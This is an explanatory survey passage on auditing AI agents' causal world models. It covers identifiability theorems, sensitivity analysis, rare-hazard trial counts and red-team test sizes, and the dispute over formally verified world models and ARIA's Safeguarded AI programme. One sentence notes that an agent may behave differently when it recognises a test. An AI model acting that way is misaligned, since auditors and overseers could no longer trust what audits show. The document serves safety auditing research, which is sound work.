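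Noise probably caused the contrastive method to collapse. The light source flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors add errors, and the filter angles affect how large these disturbances are. The theorem can be extended to noise that is simply added to the data, but the tunnel's noise does not have that form. Gamella and colleagues suggest that the method has to detect interventions among the hidden variables, which is statistically delicate when the images are noisy. In the greenhouse example, if a picture showed only V plus noise of the same spread, even the best classifier's output would have a correlation of just 0.71 with V. The tunnel images must still contain the information, though, because a network trained on labelled images reliably recovers all five inputs.

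A score of 0.891 can also be misleading. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure, the mean correlation coefficient, can approach 1 for variables that are still mixed together if the true causes are correlated. In the greenhouse example, the rotated variables A and B score 0.71, although an intervention on either would move both real controls. The learned variables V + S/2 and S + V/2, which each include half of the other cause, score 0.89 if V and S are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9. Another common measure gave a perfect score to a representation that had lost nine of ten causes, which would mislead an auditor who is worried about a missing variable.

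It is also unclear whether the theorem covers the interventions in this experiment. Gamella and colleagues describe them as shifts in the average of an input, which the theorem would not cover if the links between inputs stayed in place. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which uses the same collection of data, describes randomised assignments to individual inputs, which would cut the links. This uncertainty cannot account for the gap between the real and synthetic images, because both came from the same inputs.

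### What the failures leave open

CITRIS and the multiview method did about as badly on the synthetic copy, so noise cannot explain their results. Gamella and colleagues had checked their set-up on the kinds of synthetic data used in the original papers, consulted some of the methods' developers and searched widely over training settings. They still could not tell whether these two methods failed because an assumption was wrong or because training missed the best solution.

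Gamella and colleagues call this a reproducibility problem. A shortage of public, tested code limited which methods they could choose, and details such as how the images were prepared changed some results drastically. The contrastive method failed if the noise in the inputs did not average to zero. Some standard procedures also rely on knowing part of what the method is meant to discover. The original CITRIS experiments used the true causes to choose between trained models, which Gamella and colleagues declined to do, and the contrastive method's graph score depends on knowing how many arrows to keep.

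The experiment tests only the mixing function. The causal links between the inputs come from a computer program that follows each method's assumptions, so the results don't show whether causes in the world have linear relations. Gamella and colleagues also stress that only failure is informative, because a method that fails in such a simple system will probably fail in harder ones, while one that succeeds may still fail elsewhere. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers more complicated scenes with known causes, but goes back to simulation.

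### Causal modules in world models

*CausalVAE as a Plug-in for World Models* (Ding, Lai and colleagues, 2026) adds a causal module to existing world models. A typical world model compresses each image into a code and predicts the next code from the action. Between these two steps, the module rewrites the code as variables connected by a learned graph without loops. The researchers test it by changing one variable in a simulator, such as the position of one of three bodies that attract each other, and checking whether the model picks the correct next image from a set of candidates.

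The module raised the average success rate of eight world models on the three-body task from 12.4% to 23.7%. Across four tasks, it improved 21 of 32 results and worsened 10. It sometimes made ordinary prediction much worse. One model's score for predicting simulated chemistry ten steps ahead fell from 78% to 25%.

The causal graph may account for little of the improvement. In a separate comparison on the three-body task, the original world model scored 11.5%, the full system 31.0%, and the system without the module 27.7%. More than four fifths of the gain therefore remained without any causal structure, and presumably came from the new training schedule. In the main results, what appears to be the same combination of model and module scored only 15.0%, so the scores also depend heavily on the settings.

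Ding and colleagues prove that the module finds the true graph if the codes keep all the relevant information, the module can represent the truth, training reaches the best possible solution with unlimited data, and the module's variables exactly match the simulator's true state. The last condition supplies the variables that causal representation learning is supposed to discover. It also matters in practice. When the researchers stopped training the module to match the simulator's state, success at ordinary one-step prediction fell from 91% to 9%. The proof also assumes that only one graph minimises the training loss under these conditions. Knowing the variables does not generally ensure this, because of Markov equivalence.

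Kori and Russo examine how much of each part of a causal world model can be recovered. Known theorems show that objects can be recovered up to a swap of their labels, and the attributes of one object up to a linear mixture. Observational data identify the graph only up to Markov equivalence. Together, these partial guarantees extend to behaviour only if the same relabelling applies to every part. Suppose two robots have models that store the red block and the blue block in opposite slots. The robots will choose the same behaviour if the actions and the utility are swapped along with the blocks. But if "push red" refers to the first slot in both models, one robot will push the wrong block, even though its representation of the blocks is correct up to relabelling. Kori and Russo assume that no confounder is missing from the model, and they report no experiments.

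They conclude that a learner should aim for the weakest form of recovery that still preserves the task. *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) likewise points out that finding the true variables is sufficient but not necessary for estimating a particular effect. An agent that describes the greenhouse using A and B can make good decisions if it has learned that each unit of vent opening raises A by 0.71 and lowers B by 0.71. Using the wrong variables doesn't harm its decisions until something changes the vent's mechanism alone, as when the vent jams.

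There may be no single right set of causal variables. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a learner that keeps only temperature and current loses no information. But an auditor who wants to know what replacing the resistor would do needs a model in which resistance can change while temperature stays the same.

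### Identifiability and sensitivity analysis compared

| | Identifiability theorem | Sensitivity analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Variables | Hidden, to be learned | Usually named in advance |
| Result | One model, up to labels and scales | A range of answers for each size of violation |
| If an assumption is slightly wrong | Usually no guarantee at all | The range widens |
| What the user must defend | That the assumptions hold | A limit on how badly they fail |
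| Scope | The whole model | One effect or one decision |

The theorems offer stronger results, and an auditor who controls the interventions may be able to defend several of their assumptions. But every camera has some noise, and few mechanisms are exactly linear. Sensitivity analysis is designed for assumptions that are only roughly true, although an auditor must know what the variables are to use it.

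A theorem's conclusion can fail badly even when its assumptions are nearly true, as Buchholz and Schölkopf (2024) show in *Robustness of Nonlinear Representation Learning*. Some theorems identify the hidden variables, up to a linear mixture, if the mixing function is piecewise linear. But piecewise linear functions can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, including the mixing function of a completely wrong model. A close approximation of the wrong model then produces almost the same data as the true model. Buchholz and Schölkopf tested this with two normally distributed variables and a mixing function that twisted the cloud of points by an amount that depended on the distance from its centre. They started a network at the correct solution, which is identifiable according to the theorem, and training moved it to a simpler, wrong one.

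They also prove a result that does degrade gradually. It covers mixing functions that nearly preserve small distances, so that a slight change in the causes makes a proportionate change in the data. If Θ measures the departure from this ideal, and is small enough, some representation computed from the data has a mean correlation coefficient of at least

1 − CΘ².

Halving Θ cuts the possible loss to a quarter. This result is the closest published counterpart to a sensitivity analysis, with Θ in the role of Γ, but an auditor could not yet use it. Nobody knows the constant C for a real system. For a guarantee of 0.9, Θ can be at most 0.32 if C is 1, but only 0.03 if C is 100. The result also requires the hidden variables to be independent, which leaves no causal graph to recover, and the representation it describes is hard to compute.

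*Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) relaxes a different assumption, that separate parts of an observation are unrelated once the hidden variables are known. In chest X-rays, for example, how deeply the patient breathed in affects many regions of the image at once, so the regions stay related even among patients with the same disease. The paper bounds the error in the recovered variables by a multiple of the size of the violation. The multiple depends on how the hidden variables produce the image, so an auditor cannot calculate it from the images alone. The bound also applies to the hidden variables only as a group, and the paper leaves a version for individual variables to future work.

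*Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) proposes a measure of how badly even the best predictive representation must violate a wrong causal structure. If this violation is large, data can show that the structure is wrong. *Beyond identifiability* (2026) gives error bounds for learning from limited data, a separate problem from wrong assumptions.

### Carrying the analysis through to a decision

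None of these bounds gives the size of violation that would change an agent's decision. The greenhouse example shows how one could calculate it. Suppose that plants grew 0.3 units more per unit of vent opening in the pictures with the vents opened wider, and 0.6 units more per unit of shade in the pictures with the shade moved. The agent concludes that opening the vents helps.

This conclusion assumes that the first intervention moved only the vents. If the vent's cord also moved the shade by δ units for each unit of vent opening, the shade accounts for 0.6δ of the measured effect, and the true effect of the vents is 0.3 − 0.6δ. This effect reaches zero at δ = 0.5, the critical value for this decision. An auditor could compare that value with how far the shade moves per unit of vent opening when somebody pulls the cord.

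The same error also corrupts the learned variable. The classifier now outputs V + δS on some scale. At δ = 0.5, this output still has a correlation of 0.89 with the true vent opening. The learned shade variable is correct, so the two variables' mean correlation coefficient is 0.95. This is a good representation by the usual standard, but the evidence for opening the vents has disappeared.

The violation can be detected in this case because the two learned variables have a correlation of 0.45 in ordinary pictures, even though the vent and shade are independent. An auditor who knew they were independent would suspect the interventions, but couldn't tell from the correlation alone which intervention had moved both controls. Auditors should run a test like this before choosing a plausible δ, since it may rule out small values.

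No simple formula is available for noise, so an auditor could run the analysis as an experiment. Gamella and colleagues measured the contrastive method's performance on images with no noise and on images with the tunnel's real noise. An auditor could add noise to the synthetic copy in small steps to see whether performance declines gradually or collapses at some level. If an agent chose its actions from the learned variables, the same runs would also show how much noise it takes to change a choice and how much regret results. No published study appears to have done this for an agent.

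## Which errors an audit finds, bounds or misses

The critical δ for the greenhouse vents covers one suspected fault, a cord that also moves the shade. An agent can have any of the six kinds of causal error in "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous", and no single method handles all six. In the table, "found" means the method's result would differ if the agent had the error. "Bounded" means the method puts a limit on how large the error's effect could be without showing whether the error exists, and "missed" means the result would be the same with or without the error. The marks are inferred from each method's assumptions, and nobody appears to have tried all the methods on one agent.

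| Error | Choices under announced changes | Bounds from ordinary behaviour | Sensitivity analysis | Tests on records | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed arrow | Found if both variables matter to the agent's goal | Bounded if the agent is grounded | Missed unless the auditor also varies the graph | Found if the reversal changes an implied independence | Found if somebody can set each variable |
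| Missed confounder | Found if a trial supplies the true effect | Bounded if the agent still predicts its own actions' effects correctly | Bounded if Γ is high enough and every hidden type had some chance of each action | Found if a negative control shares the confounder | Found if somebody randomises the action |
| Missed effect of its own action | Found if the auditor can vary the agent's goals | Missed, because the method assumes the agent knows these effects | Missed, because Γ limits only common causes | Found if past actions were large enough to show the effect | Found if the test runs at full scale |
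| Wrong strength | Found if the error exceeds the margin that regret leaves | Bounded if the error appears only after a shift | Bounded if confounding produced the error | Missed unless two routes to the estimate disagree | Found if there are enough trials |
| Mechanism wrongly taken to be stable | Found if the auditor announces the right change | Bounded if the auditor knows which variables the change will fix | Missed, because Γ describes the recorded conditions | Found if the records cover both mechanisms | Found if somebody makes the change during the test |
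| Missing variable | Found if the auditor knows of the variable | Bounded if the agent is grounded | Bounded if it influenced both action and outcome | Found if it causes an association the graph forbids | Found if the test measures the harm and lasts long enough |

The method in the first column recovers only the agent's beliefs, so the auditor also needs the right answer from an experiment or another source. Causal representation learning has no column because it supplies the variables that the other methods use. A mistake in those variables can affect every column.

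Bounds from ordinary behaviour allow for confounders of any strength, but a missed confounder can still invalidate them because they hold only for a grounded agent. An agent that learned about vents only from the staff's records is not grounded.

A small experiment can miss an effect that is large at scale. Suppose each heater the agent switches on adds 0.01 pence to an hourly electricity price with a standard deviation of 2 pence. A thousand heaters would add 10 pence, which an auditor would notice within a day. But an auditor who switched a single heater on and off at random would need more than a century of hourly prices to detect its effect reliably.

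Sensitivity analysis cannot represent the mould, because the mould was a result of sealing the greenhouse, not a reason the staff sealed it. If the records include greenhouses that stayed sealed long enough to be damaged, the agent can learn that sealing does harm without knowing why. If nobody ever sealed a greenhouse for more than a day, the records don't show the damage, and raising Γ does not help.

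If an auditor tells the agent about a stronger pump, the test shows whether the agent can adapt to an announced change. Engineers may replace a pump without telling the agent, so the auditor should repeat the test without announcing the change and measure how long the agent takes to adjust.

### A variable nobody listed

An auditor can't test specifically for mould if nobody has thought of it, but can still look for results that the listed variables do not explain. For example, plants in beds that received the same treatment may grow very differently, or the same action may have different effects at two sites that look alike.

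An audit that checks only averages can miss an omitted cause that the spread of outcomes would reveal. Suppose mould spoils a fifth of the beds in a sealed greenhouse. The healthy beds grow 10 units on average and the mouldy ones 5, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. An agent that has learned the overall average predicts 9 units, which is correct on average, but growth across all the beds has a standard deviation of 2.24. An auditor who knows from unsealed greenhouses that growth in similar beds has a standard deviation of about 1 would see that something is missing from the agent's model.

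To identify the missing variable behind the anomaly, the auditor would have to compare the poor beds with the good ones and then experiment with whatever differs. Some missing variables cause no anomaly. If every greenhouse in the audit used the same fungicide, no bed would have mould, and the first sign of the missing variable would appear when an owner stopped using the fungicide.

### Rare hazards

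If a hazard occurs with probability p in each trial, n independent trials will all be free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n.

If the hazard never occurs in 300 trials, an auditor can be 95% confident only that its rate is below about 0.99%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives 29 as the number of clean trials needed to bound a rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%.

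Published safety tests are often too small to detect rare hazards. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) considers a model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand. On StrongREJECT, a test set of 313 prompts, such a model would give no harmful answers 73.1% of the time. The largest of the eight sets the paper reviews has 2,100 prompts, and a result of no harmful answers on that set puts an upper bound of 0.14% on the rate.

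The number of trials needed depends on the stakes. The gamble in "When an error in a causal model becomes dangerous", which gains 1 unit of utility or loses 10,000, is worthwhile only if the risk of loss is below one in 10,000. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials. After 300 clean trials, the risk could still be nearly 1%, and the agent would then lose about 98 units on average each time it acted.

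These figures also assume that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share equipment or operators. For example, 300 trials might consist of 30 runs on each of 10 robots. If the hazard is a manufacturing defect that shows up in every run of an affected robot, the auditor has effectively tested only 10 cases, and the bound on the share of defective robots is 26%.

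Causal knowledge can reduce the number of trials an audit needs. If a heater can fail dangerously only on very cold nights, and one night in a hundred is that cold, the auditor can simulate cold nights alone. If 299 simulated cold nights pass without a dangerous failure, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% on cold nights and below 0.01% overall. The overall figure depends on the assumption that failures happen only on very cold nights, which these trials do not test.

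### Many tests at once

An audit that checks many assumptions will produce false alarms. Suppose an auditor runs 100 independent tests at the 5% level. If every assumption is true, about five tests will still raise an alarm, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 99.4%. With 20 tests the chance is 64%.

The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests, so each of the 100 tests must meet a level of 0.05%. This prevents nearly all false alarms but also misses more real errors. The table assumes that five of the 100 assumptions are false and that a test at the 5% level has an 80% chance of detecting a false one.

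| Procedure | False assumptions detected, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Every test at 5% | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Every test at 0.05% (Bonferroni) | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Every test at 5%, then a second test of each alarm on new data | 3.2 | 0.2 |

In the first row, more than half the alarms are false. Retesting keeps most of the real detections and requires only about nine more tests, so it is usually the better choice for an auditor who can collect new data. The auditor also has to report the number of tests, because five alarms in 100 tests are what chance would produce, while five in 10 are strong evidence against the causal model.

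The correction also applies to clean trials. To be 95% confident that ten hazards all have rates below 1%, the auditor needs 528 clean trials, compared with 299 for a single hazard. The same trials can cover all ten.

### Changes after the audit

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a self-driving car that covers a million miles safely, and concludes that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. (Such a record gives 63% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, and 95% confidence that it is below three.) If other drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them, this estimate may no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume that conditions will shift, since powerful AI systems will create new situations.

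They also give a formula for how a guarantee weakens over time. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a policy that is safe according to the model is safe in reality for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If each step is a day and ε = 0.001, this lower bound is 99% after ten days and 69% after a year. An auditor could use the formula to decide when to repeat an audit, but would have to estimate ε by making a judgement about the future, because tests under present conditions cannot measure it.

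A developer can also monitor the agent in use. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a monitor that compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious policy when they diverge. How quickly it detects an error depends on what it measures. A monitor that checked the flow of water would detect a stronger pump the first time the agent opened a valve, while one that only counted disasters would take much longer. If the risk of disaster rose from one in 10,000 uses to one in 1,000, the first warning would itself be a disaster, after about 1,000 uses on average.

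An agent may also act differently when it recognises a test, in which case its behaviour during the audit is weak evidence of what it will do afterwards.

### Mistakes that auditor and agent share

An audit compares the agent's model with the auditor's, so it cannot reveal an error that both contain. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University policy brief, describes a learned driving simulator that understates the risk of skidding in rain. A car trained in this simulator may learn to drive too fast, and it will still score well if it is tested in the same simulator.

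Agreement between agent and auditor is therefore much weaker evidence when they share sources. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of being right about a drug's effect, and the auditor will agree whenever the agent is right. If the auditor works from separate data and would repeat a mistaken belief only 5% of the time, agreement raises the probability that the agent is right to 99%. If both work from the same records and the auditor would repeat the mistake 90% of the time, agreement raises it only to 82%.

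The same applies to layers of checking. If a developer and an auditor each miss 10% of dangerous errors, 1% will get past both if their failures are independent. *R-BED* recommends assuming independence only with evidence for it. Without such evidence, the share that both miss could be anything from 0 to 10%, and at 10% the audit catches nothing that the developer missed.

Zhang and colleagues point out that a public agency buying a self-driving shuttle may have to rely on the vendor's own simulator, because only the vendor knows the details of the sensors and their faults. They recommend that independent parties evaluate the system and choose the test conditions. For causal errors, the data should be independent too, because a second auditor given the same hospital records, with blood pressure missing, would probably repeat the first auditor's mistake.

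### What an audit contributes to a safety argument

Aircraft and medical device engineers must show that a system is acceptably safe in its intended setting, with evidence for each step of the argument. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that prediction alone is not enough to do this. The engineer also needs to know how safety changes when visibility deteriorates or a sensor degrades, and under what conditions the answer holds. According to Zou, current world models usually don't include these assumptions and limits.

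*Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes world models that combine causal links, probabilities and explicit constraints to describe the circumstances in which a system can operate safely. Engineers can then trace a hazard back to its causes and derive a requirement from them.

For example, ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the grip between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the car can see 40 metres ahead, it must stay below 84 km/h on a dry road (μ = 0.7) and below 64 km/h on a wet one (μ = 0.4). If rain also reduces visibility to 25 metres, the limit falls to 50 km/h. A model that learned only from accident records might treat rain as harmless, because human drivers slow down in it. A causal model that uses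 this formula also shows that new tyres change μ, so the speed limits must be recalculated.

Zou and colleagues illustrate their method with examples from autonomous driving. The examples can show that the method is workable, but only a comparison with ordinary hazard analysis could show whether it finds more hazards. The method depends on a complete graph, because a hazard whose cause is missing from the graph leads to no requirement.

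The Stanford brief concludes that no existing benchmark is adequate for judging a world model in safety-critical use. Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* builds on the brief and ties validation to a model's intended use rather than its type. Its questions for a deployment include what real-world evidence supports the model, where the model stops being reliable, and who can halt deployment.

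An audit of causal assumptions can answer some of these questions with a conditional claim. The table gives an invented example for the greenhouse agent.

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Conclusion | The agent's regret is at most 2% of the achievable yield |
| Interventions covered | Any setting of the vents, heaters and shades, and any of three tested pumps |
| Conditions | Outdoor temperatures from −10°C to 35°C |
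| Strength of confounding | No hidden factor changed the odds of the staff's recorded actions by more than a factor of 2 |
| Rare events | The heating fails on fewer than 1% of nights, with 95% confidence, from 300 clean simulated nights |
| Untested assumptions | The simulator is right about frost, and no unlisted disease is present |
| When the claim lapses | A new crop, an untested pump, or a week of yields outside the predicted range |

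The 95% applies only to the simulated nights, so auditors should not report it as confidence in the whole claim. If the claim depends on four assumptions, each with a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true could be as low as 80%.

The claim also covers only part of the system. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, describes how errors in observation, memory, execution or later updates can lead to unsafe decisions. An agent with a correct causal model can still flood the beds if its moisture sensor is broken.

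### The dispute over verified world models

Dalrymple and colleagues propose an approach called guaranteed safe AI, which requires more than a conditional claim based on tests. A developer writes down a world model and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier program then has to prove that the AI system meets the specification according to the model, or at least prove an upper limit on the probability of a violation. The researchers rank world models by how much safety each type would provide if it worked. A trained black-box simulator is at level 1, a causal model that human experts have fully audited is at level 3, and a model proven to be a sound abstraction of the laws of physics is at level 4.

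Supporters of explicit models argue that people can inspect them, while the assumptions behind a set of tests often stay hidden. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theory later reduced failures to less than 0.4% per decade. The comparison is a good argument for models, but engineers also had to measure how steel and stone behave before they could rely on the theory.

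Critics doubt that anyone can establish a comparable fit for the settings where advanced AI would be most dangerous. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. Engineers verified that the lander's software was free of certain internal faults, but they did not prove that the lander would land or that a defective transistor would not stop the software. By one estimate Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even verifying the software perfectly would leave about 80% of the risk. Dickson adds that modelling the effects of a new virus precisely would require data about the human body that nobody can collect.

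In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a proof about a world model still leaves developers with the problem of showing that the model matches the world, so "you've just moved it around a bit". Hatfield-Dodds would rather developers spent the time asking directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that a model can be reliable without being exact. For example, a model might set only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature. If the real temperature always stays below that limit, any proof that relies on the limit holds, even though the model cannot predict the exact temperature. Supporters call such a model a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and perhaps more. Dalrymple and colleagues add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

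Hatfield-Dodds replied in the comments on Ammann's post that monitoring would be pointless if developers had a guarantee. This is too strong, since a guarantee that depends on stated conditions gives developers a reason to monitor those conditions. Hatfield-Dodds also argued that sound models precise enough to be useful are not feasible, which is a serious problem. The bounds in "What observed behaviour leaves undetermined" are sound if their assumptions hold, but in the medical example they are too wide to rule out either treatment. Soundness is also hard to check. One reading of 51 degrees would refute the limit of 50, but 300 readings below it show only that the temperature exceeds the limit less than about 1% of the time.

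The two sides sometimes have different proposals in mind. Dickson considers proofs that a given DNA sequence is harmless to people. A co-author of the 2024 paper replied in the same comments that the aim was much narrower. Under that proposal, a safety board would list the permitted sequences, and a verified "gatekeeper" would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. The proof would need to model the machine but not the human body, although the board could still be wrong about a sequence.

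An AI that could reliably carry out dangerous plans would be less direct evidence that sufficiently accurate world models are possible than supporters argue. The recovery theorems suggest that such an AI would have an accurate model of what its plans depend on. But that model could be implicit in a network that nobody can inspect. Richens and colleagues also found that a capable but imperfect agent need not have learned about improbable events, which safety proofs often have to cover.

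An explicit world model written by a language model can pass formal checks and still be inaccurate. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026), five language models turned descriptions of nine simple games into formal models, three times each. Of the 135 results, 134 passed checks that the formal model ran and was internally consistent, for example that its probabilities added up to 1. All 135 passed an automatic checklist of expected content. Yet only 28 had the same structure as the reference model over the first three moves, even ignoring differences in names. The most common error was added structure.

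| Language model | Exact matches, out of 27 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 |

Some of the mismatches may be harmless, because a model also loses points for splitting one state into two equivalent ones. The result gives some support to both sides. As critics would expect, internal checks did not show whether a model fitted the game, but the researchers could find the differences because the models were explicit. They also had a reference to compare each model with, which nobody has for a hospital or a city.

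Research on the proposal has continued. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a priority and describes them as challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) suggests that agents should learn models that a program can analyse formally, along with a measure of how far each simplified model departs from the original. A verifier could then allow for that error, but the measure would have to remain valid in conditions the agent had not yet met.

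The largest test is Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple started at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the programme cancelled its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have the necessary abilities. The programme now concentrates on tools for modelling and proof, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration is a verified firewall. Dalrymple gives speed and faster feedback as the reasons for turning to software. Critics also have the least to object to in software, because the gap between a formal model and the real system is smallest there.

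Ammann set out the programme's revised plan in *Safeguarded AI* in May 2026, by which time the programme considered timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Ammann expects that as AI makes proofs easier to find, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully. Ammann therefore largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds about where the difficulty lies, but does not accept that the effort would be better spent elsewhere. Hatfield-Dodds has asked for a demonstration project. The programme is funding applications to real systems, including some with physical parts, and is due to finish at the end of 2027.
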